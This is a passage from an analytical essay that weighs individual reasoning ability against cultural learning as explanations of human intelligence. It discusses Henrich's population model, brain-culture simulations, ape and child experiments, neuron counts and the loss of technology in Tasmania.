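In a 2013 conference talk, *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, Pinker still put reasoning about cause and effect at the centre of his account and presented language as a way to exchange the results. Henrich and Muthukrishna's *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) criticises what they call the "Great Brain" theory of innovation. They quote an earlier line of Pinker's in which an inventor "knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and produces something. They object that several people have often invented the same thing independently, including calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural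 selection, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. This is a good argument against the idea that innovation depends on irreplaceable geniuses, but it doesn't show that ability was unimportant, since the people who put the ingredients together may all have been unusually able.

### Henrich's model of skill and population

If copying the best person drives improvement, the number of people to choose from should matter. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, expressed this as an equation to explain how a population could lose useful skills, as he believes the people of Tasmania did after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

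Imagine *N* people who learn a craft from each other, each with some level of skill. In every generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person. They usually do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Two numbers describe their attempts:

- α (alpha) is how far the most common result falls short of the person copied. Crafts that are hard to learn have a high α.
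- β (beta) is how widely the results vary. It has nothing to do with the β that stands for the rising difficulty of ideas in AI research.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. That tail puts the average 0.577β above the peak, where β measures how widely skill varies. The most skilled of *N* people will, on average, be β ln(*N*) above the population's average, where ln is the natural logarithm.

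The change from one generation to the next then has two parts. Choosing the best person to copy raises skill by β ln(*N*). Copying imperfectly lowers it by α, but the lucky results in the long tail give back 0.577β. Adding these together gives:

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Average skill rises if the second term is larger than α. The two balance when the population is:

*N** = e^(α/β − 0.577)

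If α/β is 7, the threshold is about 616 people. If α/β is 8, it is about 1,674. Each further unit of difficulty multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.7. The table shows the change in skill per generation when β is 1:

| People learning from each other | Easier craft (α = 7) | Harder craft (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −2.82 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −0.52 |
| 4,000 | +1.87 | +0.87 |

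A population that shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000 keeps improving at the easier craft, though more slowly, and begins to lose the harder one. This could happen without anyone becoming less intelligent. If a talented person occasionally reinvented the lost skill, the next generation would lose it again.

### What the model assumes

*N* counts the people who learn from each other, which may be far fewer than the population, or may include people from more than one group if neighbouring groups mix. Henrich also assumes that every learner can identify the most skilled person and has access to them. If learners chose a teacher at random, the term with *N* in it would disappear and population size would make no difference. But if people copy the most skilled person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, Henrich finds that change is slower and the threshold stays the same.

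How much a larger population helps also depends on the shape of the distribution. With a Gumbel distribution, the best of a million people is twice as far above average as the best of a thousand. With a normal distribution, the best of a thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so a larger population helps much less. Henrich checked his result with a logistic distribution and found the same pattern, but this is a weak test because the logistic's upper tail is almost the same shape as the Gumbel's.

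The equation also holds α fixed, so skill would rise or fall forever at a constant rate. Henrich expects a shrinking population to settle on simpler tools that are easier to copy, which requires α to fall as the craft becomes simpler. He hoped that archaeologists would estimate α and β for real tools by experiment. The model shows that a smaller population could cause people to lose skills, but without those estimates we can't use it to calculate how many people a particular craft requires.

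### How culture could have enlarged the brain

Henrich's equation takes the human brain as given. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) lets the brain evolve as well. It proposes that brains evolved to be larger so that they could store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal learns it alone or from others, and tests this in a computer simulation.

Each run starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals and lasts 200,000 generations, roughly the time since humans and chimpanzees separated. Individuals inherit their brain size and their tendency to learn from others from a single parent, with small mutations. They then learn from that parent or on their own. Later they may learn again, on their own or from a more knowledgeable member of the parent's generation. One in ten moves to another group. Finally, each individual dies or survives to reproduce.

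A larger brain makes an individual more likely to die before it can reproduce. With no knowledge, the chance is 1% at brain size 10, 25% at size 50 and 100% at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, but nobody can know more than their brain can hold. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members.

The researchers varied four parameters. (Their λ is different from the duplication penalty.)

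| Parameter | Meaning | What favours runaway growth |
|---|---|---|
| τ (tau) | Share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner typically acquires | Close to 1 |
| ζ (zeta) | Share of its own brain that an individual can typically fill by learning alone | Neither very low nor very high |
| λ (lambda) | How much knowledge reduces the risk of death | High |
| φ (phi) | How strongly reproduction favours the most knowledgeable | Just above zero |

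If an individual has a brain of size 10, ζ is 0.5 and τ is 0.9, learning alone will typically give it 5 units of knowledge. Copying someone who knows 8 units will give it about 7.2, so copying is better. But if the best available teacher knows only 4, copying gives 3.6, and learning alone is better. Copying therefore can't become established until some individuals know enough that others gain more by copying them than by learning alone.

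Once copying becomes advantageous, a feedback loop can begin. Knowledge helps sustain larger brains and larger groups. Larger groups hold more knowledge, which favours still larger brains and a longer youth in which to learn. The researchers count a simulated species as having cumulative culture when an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge alone.

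Few runs reached this point. When individuals relied on social learning from the start, τ had to be above about 0.85. When they all started by learning alone, which is more realistic, τ had to be almost 1. The researchers say their assumptions were somewhat biased against social learning, so the real threshold may be lower. They also found that strong competition to reproduce makes this point harder to reach. If the most knowledgeable few have nearly all the offspring, large-brained individuals who learn alone take over early, and the population loses the variation it needs to develop social learning. Many of these populations die out.

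The results fit real animals in some respects. Among simulated species that mostly learn socially, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The fit is worse for the length of youth, whose correlation with brain size is 0.17 in the simulation and 0.61 in real primates, although the two measures aren't quite the same. The researchers didn't choose their parameters to match real species, and they built in the assumptions that knowledge saves lives and supports larger groups. The simulation therefore shows only that culture could have driven brain growth. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) reports a similar runaway process in a separate simulation, provided that individuals occasionally invent useful behaviours that are hard to learn.

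The simulation also complicates Yudkowsky's argument from the growth of the brain, because a larger brain is better at learning alone, whatever caused it to grow. A species that evolved large brains for culture would also become better at solving problems individually, so we can't tell from the fossil record of brain size which ability natural selection favoured.

### Was every intelligence explosion social?

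In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the social account to the whole history of intelligence. They use "intelligence explosion" more broadly than Good did, for any great leap in intelligence, including past ones. They claim that each earlier explosion produced "a new, socially aggregated unit of cognition" rather than upgrading individual brains.

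Those who credit culture and cooperation for the gains give three examples. Primate intelligence increased with group size. Language then let people accumulate knowledge that no individual had to reconstruct. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy.

Evans and his co-authors, all on a research team at Google, expect AI to continue this sequence. They expect billions of people and AI agents to work together in changing combinations, with agents copying themselves, dividing up a task and recombining the results. They see a small version of this inside single AI models, whose written reasoning can resemble a debate. They call the idea of a single mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They conclude that developers should put as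 much work into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

The essay is short and offers little evidence for its historical claims. Its first example undermines its argument, because primates in larger groups tend to have larger brains, and a larger brain is an upgrade to the individual. The essay also says that habitat difficulty was not what mattered, which is too strong. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that brain size in primates also correlates with range size and variety of diet, and that group size doesn't predict brain size in hoofed animals or carnivores. *The coevolution of cognition and sociality* (Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) notes that group living can even reduce the need for intelligence, because companions can remove some of the uncertainty an animal would otherwise face alone.

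Evans and his co-authors also appeal to the major evolutionary transitions, a list of turning points in the history of life that the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith set out in 1995. The list has eight entries:

| Before and after | Did separate units combine? | Did it change thinking or learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Free replicating molecules → molecules in compartments | Yes | No |
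| Separate genes → chromosomes | Yes | No |
| RNA as both gene and enzyme → DNA and proteins | No | No |
| Simple cells → complex cells with a nucleus | Yes | No |
| Asexual clones → sexual populations | Partly | No |
| Single-celled organisms → animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Only later, in animals |
| Solitary animals → colonies with members that don't breed | Yes | Yes, in some colonies |
| Primate societies → human societies with language | Partly | Yes |

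The list supports the general idea that small units often combine into larger ones, but most of its entries have nothing to do with thinking. Language is the only one of the essay's own examples on the list. Nervous systems, which matter more to the history of intelligence than most of the entries, don't have an entry of their own. Treating an animal as a society of cells would bring nervous systems under the claim, but a single brain would then also count as a social achievement, and the claim could no longer distinguish a society of minds from one very capable mind.

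The transitions also suggest a different future from the one in the essay. Several of them produced a new individual whose parts could no longer live independently. An animal's cells, for example, share one set of genes, and almost none of them can give rise to a new animal. If AI agents combined in the same way, the result might look less like a loose society with changing membership and more like the single mind that Evans and his co-authors reject.

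Writing is the best example for those who credit culture and cooperation with the gains, because it let people do new things without any change in their brains. It is less clear how much writing mattered early on, since Hanson doubts that it was much use to early farmers.

### What individuals still have to supply

Culture can't explain why only humans built so much of it. People have tried raising chimpanzees as humans, and Boyd and colleagues say this doesn't work, so something about individual human minds must be different. Boyd and colleagues think the crucial difference is how we learn from others, and that general reasoning matters less. A better ability to learn from others would still be an improvement in individuals, even if most of the benefit appeared only in groups.

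Someone also has to make the discoveries that others copy. In a simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, social learners did best when their ancestors were good at learning alone. If those ancestors were poor at it, copying could still win, but the species ended up with smaller brains and less knowledge. If they were too good at it, few of their descendants copied. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that our ancestors may have been about as inventive as chimpanzees.

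Better learners can also make up for a smaller population. In Henrich's equation, lowering α/β from 8 to 7 has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying the population by 2.7, and lowering it from 8 to 5 is equivalent to a twentyfold increase. Anything that helps people see more quickly what an expert is doing, including a better understanding of cause and effect, could therefore have the same effect as adding many more people. This means that individuals who reason in the way Pinker describes would be very useful in Henrich's model.

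Groups also need members who don't just copy the best current solution. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that populations can be too well connected, because everyone may adopt an early success before anyone has developed the alternatives. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900. Ford's Model T, launched in 1908, beat it on price and range, and electric cars largely disappeared from American roads for a century. Henrich and Muthukrishna regard this as the country getting stuck on the worse solution, but perhaps nobody could yet make a good enough battery.

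## Comparing humans with other animals

Both accounts require some difference between the minds of individual humans and other apes, but not the same kind. If people are better at reasoning in general, they should outdo other apes at every sort of problem. If they are mainly better at learning from each other, the gap should be widest on problems that involve other people.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

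In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose that age because the children had not yet been to school or learned to read. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and were ten years old on average.

Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The other six were about people, such as copying a solution after watching someone else use it, or working out what someone was trying and failing to do.

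| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which children then use to acquire everything else. They found no support for the view that humans simply have more general intelligence.

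The tie is less convincing when we look at the individual tasks. Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. For example, they correctly used a noise to locate a reward 85% of the time, compared with 61% for chimpanzees. On the fourth task, a single attempt to get a reward with a stick, only 23% of children succeeded, compared with 74% of chimpanzees. Without that task, children would lead on causality by about 80% to 63%.

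Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's intentions. That is close to Pinker's view. They suggest that this understanding evolved first for dealing with people and spread to objects later, but their results provide no evidence about which came first.

A common objection is that humans ran all the tests, so only the apes had to deal with another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or an ape. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and boldness didn't predict their social scores. Herrmann and colleagues add that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. This partly supports the objection, because people have bred dogs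 to live with humans. The dogs' success suggests that the social tasks measure how well an animal gets on with humans in particular.

The children's age is a bigger difficulty. They had been talking for about a year, so they had already absorbed some culture, and their brains were still growing. Adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, but a test of two-year-olds can't show how much of that advantage comes from a maturing brain and how much from teaching. The results count against the idea that, from infancy, humans are ahead by the same margin in everything. They are still compatible with Yudkowsky's version of general ability, since he suggested that getting better at modelling other individuals may have been one of the early steps.

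### A puzzle box with three stages

Herrmann's team tested participants one at a time, but culture accumulates in groups. Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and reported the results in 2012 in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, then apple, then grapes for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

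Each of four groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours. Only one of the 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage, and four more reached the second. None of the capuchins reached the third stage in 53 hours, and two reached the second. The children, aged three and four, had only two and a half hours, but 15 of the 35 reached the third stage. In four more groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to work the whole box, but this helped the others very little.

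Children told each other what to do 23 times, with advice such as "push that button there". They also gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. Chimpanzees and capuchins never did either. Children who received more help got further:

| Stage reached | Children | Were taught | Mostly copied what they had just seen | Were given a reward | Had none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
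| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues also checked other explanations for the animals' failure. High-ranking animals didn't consistently keep the others away from the box, and theft of rewards didn't seem to discourage successful animals. The animals also didn't settle for the carrot they got in the first stage, since they kept trying the buttons and dials after solving it.

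It is harder to show that the help caused the children's success. A clever child might be better at both copying and solving the box. Dean and colleagues answer that this can't explain the teaching and the gifts, because those came from someone else. But there were only eight groups of children, and one able child could have supplied demonstrations, advice and stickers to everyone else in a group. A child who stayed by the box longer would also have received more of all three and practised more.

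Dean and colleagues also didn't test whether a child could solve the box alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) did, and found that children could reach the last stage without help. The box therefore shows children building on earlier steps, which is enough for one definition of cumulative culture but not for the stricter, widely used one, which requires a result that no individual could have invented.

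In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner made a similar point about the chimpanzees. She said that they can imitate and help each other, and that the results don't show that they lack cumulative culture altogether. The experiment is still good evidence that young children treat a new problem as something to solve together, but it is weaker evidence that they *need* to. Only such a need would support an explanation based on culture over one based on individual ability.

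### Do chimpanzees have better memories than people?

Some people go further and claim that chimpanzees have better *working memory* than we do. This is the basic mental skill of holding information in mind while using it. If they are right, it would be hard to credit human success to better individual brains. The claim goes back to Inoue and Matsuzawa's 2007 paper *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, which describes tests of a young chimpanzee called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared briefly on a touch screen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. Even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly to look around the screen, he was right about 79% of the time, well above any of the nine university students tested.

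However, Ayumu had been working with numerals on a touch screen since he was four, and he did ten sessions of 50 trials on this test, while each student did one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people became as accurate as Ayumu after practice. In *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010), two students did substantially better than he had after training. The original comparison also depended on one exceptional animal. Ayumu's mother, Ai, took the same test and scored below the students' average.

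Matsuzawa said of the claim that practised humans do as well, "Really, I cannot believe this" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2014). He has since reported about 80% accuracy with eight numerals, which is harder than the five-numeral task that the practised humans matched. Very few individuals of either species have had long training, so the studies can't rank the two species precisely. But the popular claim depends on comparing a trained chimpanzee with untrained people, and the gap disappeared once people practised.

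On other tests chimpanzees seem to do worse. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the evidence in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that a chimpanzee can hold two items in mind, give or take one, which is level with a child of four or five. The traditional figure for human adults is seven, give or take two. Both figures are rough, because Read first inferred the chimpanzee figure from how chimpanzees crack nuts, and some psychologists put the human figure nearer four. In one foraging test, some of the 13 zoo chimpanzees remembered at least the last four places they had searched.

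If Read and colleagues are roughly right, this is some of the best evidence for general ability among the animal experiments. In people, working memory correlates with reading, arithmetic and reasoning about unfamiliar problems, none of which is specifically social. Their account could also explain Herrmann's tie. A child of two and a half would still have a smaller working memory than an adult chimpanzee, so we wouldn't expect her to be ahead on physical tasks yet, even if human brains eventually become much better at them.

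### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that every known animal tradition is something individuals can learn on their own, or a combination of a few such things. The University of St Andrews' *Do as I do* (2024) explains a related view, called the zone of latent solutions, in which ape traditions arise because several members of a group work out the same thing independently. If so, apes can't build on each other's discoveries, because none of them ever learns anything it couldn't have worked out alone.

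van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this with two groups totalling 66 chimpanzees. For three months, none of them managed to open a box that required three steps. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group to open it. Over the next three months, 14 others learned to do so, and their place in the group's social network helped to predict when. Observations in the wild suggest something similar. Researchers gave stone tools to wild chimpanzees who didn't crack nuts, although a community nearby did. They still didn't crack any, according to Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*.

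Bridges and colleagues published a parallel experiment with bumblebees in the same week. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar water. Untrained colonies failed for up to 24 days. Even the researchers had to add a temporary reward after the first step to train demonstrators. A third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without a reward for the first.

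These experiments show that some animals can learn from others what they had long failed to discover. They don't show culture accumulating, because humans supplied the discovery and no animal improved on it. No experiment could rule out that a chimpanzee would eventually have solved the box unaided. Most of the chimpanzees still hadn't solved it after three months with a demonstrator.

The bees are a problem for the view that humans are special because they can copy what they couldn't invent themselves. A bumblebee's brain has roughly a million neurons, so the ability must either be common or come in very different degrees. Edwin van Leeuwen himself thinks the main cause of the difference in culture may lie elsewhere. In an interview for Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, he said that humans are much more inclined to learn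 from others and readily pick up behaviour that seems pointless, whereas chimpanzees mostly don't. The following year, he and another team reported an exception in *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics* (van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues, 2025), which describes chimpanzees acquiring habits from each other that have no practical use.

### Cumulative or open-ended?

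In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Nature Human Behaviour, late 2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argue that other species also inherit useful changes, sometimes very accurately, and build on them, but that only human culture is open-ended. For example, a young leafcutter ant queen starts her fungus garden with a piece of her mother's, and over millions of years the ants' crop has become quite different from wild fungi. But ants can only go on growing fungus, while human culture has no such obvious limit. People who can make a spear can go on to make a calendar, a legal system or a vaccine.

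They suggest that the reason may be the ability to plan long sequences with goals inside other goals. Making porridge means fetching a bowl, finding the oats and heating the milk, and each of these has its own steps. Animals that can't keep track of such a structure can still improve a technique, but they will eventually run out of improvements they can carry out.

This proposal falls between the two sides. It treats the range of human culture as what needs explaining, as Henrich would, but explains it by a mental ability that would be useful to someone working alone. It also fits well with Read's work, since Read and colleagues divide working memory into parts, one of which sets goals and sub-goals and controls the order of actions.

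Open-endedness is hard to test, however, because biologists have watched most animal traditions for a few decades at most, and a culture that changes slowly looks much like one that has reached its limit. Early humans made similar stone handaxes for more than a million years, and an observer who saw only that period might well have concluded that human culture had reached its limit too.

### Counting neurons

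Comparing brain anatomy might show whether human brains are unusual enough to explain what humans do. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. Her team found about 86 billion neurons in a human brain, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer most closely involved in reasoning and planning. An African elephant has around 257 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, roughly a third as many as the human cortex.

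The long-finned pilot whale has an estimated 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as we have. The whale and human estimates come from different teams that used different counting methods, so the comparison is uncertain. Whales have no hands and can't make fire, which would limit what even a very clever whale could build.

Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain has about as many neurons as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. On this view, our brain is an enlarged version of the ordinary primate design. That would count against the idea that humans succeeded because of a radically better way of thinking, though we can learn very little from a neuron count about how the neurons connect.

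Henrich and Muthukrishna draw a different conclusion from the same growth. They say that our ancestors gained 56 billion neurons over about two million years, and that natural selection favoured these neurons because they helped with learning from others and teaching, rather than with solving problems individually. The neuron count can't support that explanation because, as with brain size, extra neurons would help with both.

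### Group size, diet and the brain

Another approach is to look at how other species with large brains live. According to the *social brain hypothesis*, primates evolved large brains to cope with living in groups, where they have to remember who is related to whom, who is friendly and who cheats. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that primates with more neocortex relative to the rest of the brain tend to live in larger groups. He extended the trend to humans and estimated a natural group size of about 150.

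The trend is too loose to give a figure that precise. When Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated the calculation in 2021 with newer data and several statistical methods, the plausible range was from a handful of people to more than 500.

The trend itself may not hold either. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species, allowing for body size and how closely related the species are. They found that diet predicted brain size, but group size did not. Fruit eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf eaters of the same weight, perhaps because fruit is harder to find and often harder to get at. Defenders of the social brain hypothesis can reply that the hypothesis is about the neocortex, whereas this study measured the whole brain.

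Researchers may keep getting different answers because they include different explanations in their analyses, as Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind had already suggested in 2019. They tested every possible combination of six common explanations, including diet and group size, and their conclusion depended on which ones they included. Body size accounts for most of the variation in brain size between primates, which leaves little for the other explanations to account for. Those explanations also tend to be correlated, since a species that eats fruit may also range further and live in bigger groups.

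Even a firm result would do little to distinguish between the two accounts. A primate could find fruit by working out where it grows or by following an older relative who knows. Henrich and Muthukrishna therefore treat their theory as a combination of the social brain hypothesis and the ecological one. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a correlation between brain size and group size doesn't show which mental skills the extra tissue supports.

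### An energy budget for the brain

In a 2018 Nature paper, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to go beyond correlational evidence by modelling how a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body as she grows up. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it lets her acquire skills that let her obtain more. They used the model to calculate the pattern of growth that natural selection would favour.

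The answer depends on which of four kinds of challenge she faces: getting food alone, getting food with a partner, competing with another individual, or joining her group in competing against another group. González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of these challenges and compared the resulting brain and body sizes with those of real people. The best match was 60% getting food alone, 30% getting food with a partner, 10% competition between groups, and no competition between individuals.

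The percentages describe how often each kind of challenge arises, so the 30% for cooperation does not mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth of the human brain. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and needs less skill herself. Only the challenge of finding food on one's own makes them larger. Competition between individuals tends to produce an arms race, in which everyone has a bigger brain to feed but gets no more food.

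Taken alone, this supports the general-ability account. But the model produces a human-sized brain only if learning stays useful for a long time. If someone soon learns everything useful she can from her surroundings, a larger brain wastes energy. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept learning useful, because there was always more to learn from other people. In that case, environmental challenges drove brain growth and culture allowed it to continue, so both accounts are essential to the explanation.

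In 2024 González-Forero used a later version of the model to study the brain sizes of seven hominin species, and found that they could have grown without any direct selection for larger brains. Selection acted on fertility instead, and brain size rose with it because the two are linked during development. The link appeared only under certain conditions, which again included a difficult environment and something like cumulative culture. Yudkowsky's argument from the fossil record assumes that brains grew because extra thinking gave a net advantage, so it would need rethinking if this model is right. Both models leave out a great deal, though, and a model may match the actual brain sizes while being wrong about why they evolved.

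### What Neanderthal brains can tell us

Neanderthals are the obvious test of whether brain size is enough. Their brains were at least as large as ours, but they died out around 40,000 years ago, soon after our species spread through Europe. Boyd and colleagues note that Neanderthals kept to temperate parts of Eurasia, whereas modern humans had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago.

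Brain size can mislead, because some brain tissue serves the body and eyes. Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar argued in 2013 that Neanderthals had heavier bodies and larger eyes than modern humans, and so had less brain left over for other things, including social life. Their argument depends on estimating the size of the brain's visual areas from the size of the eye sockets, which is an indirect measure.

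Brain shape may matter more than size. Neanderthal skulls were long and low, while ours are round. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found that the earliest members of our own species, some 300,000 years ago, already had brains of modern size but not modern shape. The round form developed gradually and was complete only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, which overlaps with the period when tools and art became more varied. Supporters of general ability can take this as a sign that brains were still improving in ways that size doesn't reveal. But a skull preserves only the outline of a brain, and nobody knows how the rounder shape affected thinking.

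Supporters of the cultural explanation can point to population size instead. Ancient DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups and often had children with close relatives. In Henrich's model, this would have been enough to keep their tools simple even if each Neanderthal was as clever as we are. The bones fit both explanations. To tell them apart, we would need populations that differ in size or isolation but whose members have the same kind of brain, and we can find those only in our own species.

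## Human populations that lost or gained technology

Henrich assumes that mental abilities are the same throughout our species, and Boyd and colleagues argue that local genetic changes did little to help people settle new habitats. If they are right, inborn ability can't explain why some human populations have far simpler tools than others. One possible explanation is the number of people each population's members could learn from. Islands and other isolated places are useful for testing this because their population sizes and contact with other groups vary so much. But islands also differ in climate, food and raw materials, any of which could affect what people make.

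### Lost in Darien

In 1854 a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama to look for a canal route. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, uses their story as evidence that people can't survive on intelligence alone.

The men were experienced in the wild, but they ignored advice from the Cuna, the indigenous people of the area, and soon ran short of food. When their fishhook broke they couldn't catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, hooks, fish traps and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. At a crucial moment, separated groups tried to signal by firing into the air, but nobody heard. The Cuna signalled with drums, because low notes carry further through forest. The men poisoned themselves with several plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Most survived on palm nuts, which dissolved their teeth. Six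 men died of starvation or poisoning before a British survey team, travelling in Cuna canoes with Cuna guides, rescued the other 21.

Henrich points out that our ancestors foraged for about two million years, so if people could do anything by instinct or quick thinking, it should be foraging. Howler and spider monkeys were thriving in the same forest. He adds that even monkeys from elsewhere would outlast humans there, but that is a guess.

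The expedition had other troubles, though. BookPage's review of a history of the journey mentions unreliable maps, fever, parasites, rusted weapons, fear of attack and thoughts of mutiny. In his 1856 pamphlet *Over Darien by a ship canal*, Cullen called the expedition "mismanaged", but he still wanted a canal there, so he had a motive to blame the leadership rather than the route. Even clever people have little chance to experiment when they are sick, frightened and on the move.

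We also hear about such expeditions because they went wrong. Nobody has recorded every party that entered unfamiliar country, so we can't say how often newcomers survived. The first people to reach Australia or the Arctic had no locals to learn from. They probably moved in gradually and adapted techniques they already had, which fits Henrich's account, but somebody still had to invent the new ones.

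### How the Polar Inuit lost their kayaks

Boyd and his co-authors describe a better case, in which people lost techniques in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and that their snow houses lacked the long entrances that keep heat in. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few fish in local streams. They remembered the missing tools but didn't know how to make them.

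Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their new kayaks resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones that other Greenlanders used, which suggests that they copied the newcomers' design.

This is stronger evidence than Strain's expedition because we can compare the same population before and after. Neither the climate nor anyone's inborn ability is likely to have changed enough in forty years to explain the loss, and people wouldn't have readopted the tools so quickly if they had given them up as useless. But the knowledge disappeared because the experts died suddenly, whereas Henrich's equation describes a slow decline over many generations of imperfect copying. His main example of that decline is Tasmania.

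### What disappeared in Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge and left a strait 200 km wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, according to Henrich's 2004 paper. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

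It is tempting to count the whole difference as a loss, but the evidence varies from item to item:

| Technology | Evidence that Tasmanians once had it | When it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Bone tools | Tools at several sites, the oldest at least 18,000 years old | Declined from 8,000 years ago and gone by about 3,500 |
| Fishing | Fish bones at sites 8,000 to 5,000 years old | Gone by 3,800 years ago |
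| Cold-weather clothing | Wear on bone tools that people probably used to make it | Unknown, perhaps along with the bone tools |
| Boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, barbed spears | None as direct as this, but mainland Australians had them | Unknown, and Tasmanians may never have had them |

Bone tools declined gradually. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 3,000 years later there were fifteen. The evidence for fishing is less secure, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones remain common at later sites, where fish bones are absent. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished, since other foragers on cool coasts did.

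Henrich attributes the loss to the rising sea, which reduced the number of people who could learn from each other. He estimates that the population fell from about 5,000 to 2,000. In his equation, people can lose their harder skills after such a fall while easier ones keep improving. This fits the evidence better than a general decline in ability would, because the stone tools became smaller and finer while the bone tools were disappearing. Krist Vaesen, a philosopher and later a leading critic of the theory, tested the model in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012). He found that the loss still occurs if skill follows an ordinary bell curve, though the effect is somewhat weaker.

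In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after giving up bone points, Tasmanians were weaving baskets, building waterproof shelters, mining and processing ochre, and learning a large stock of songs and stories. If isolation removes the hardest skills first, bone points should have outlasted most of these activities.

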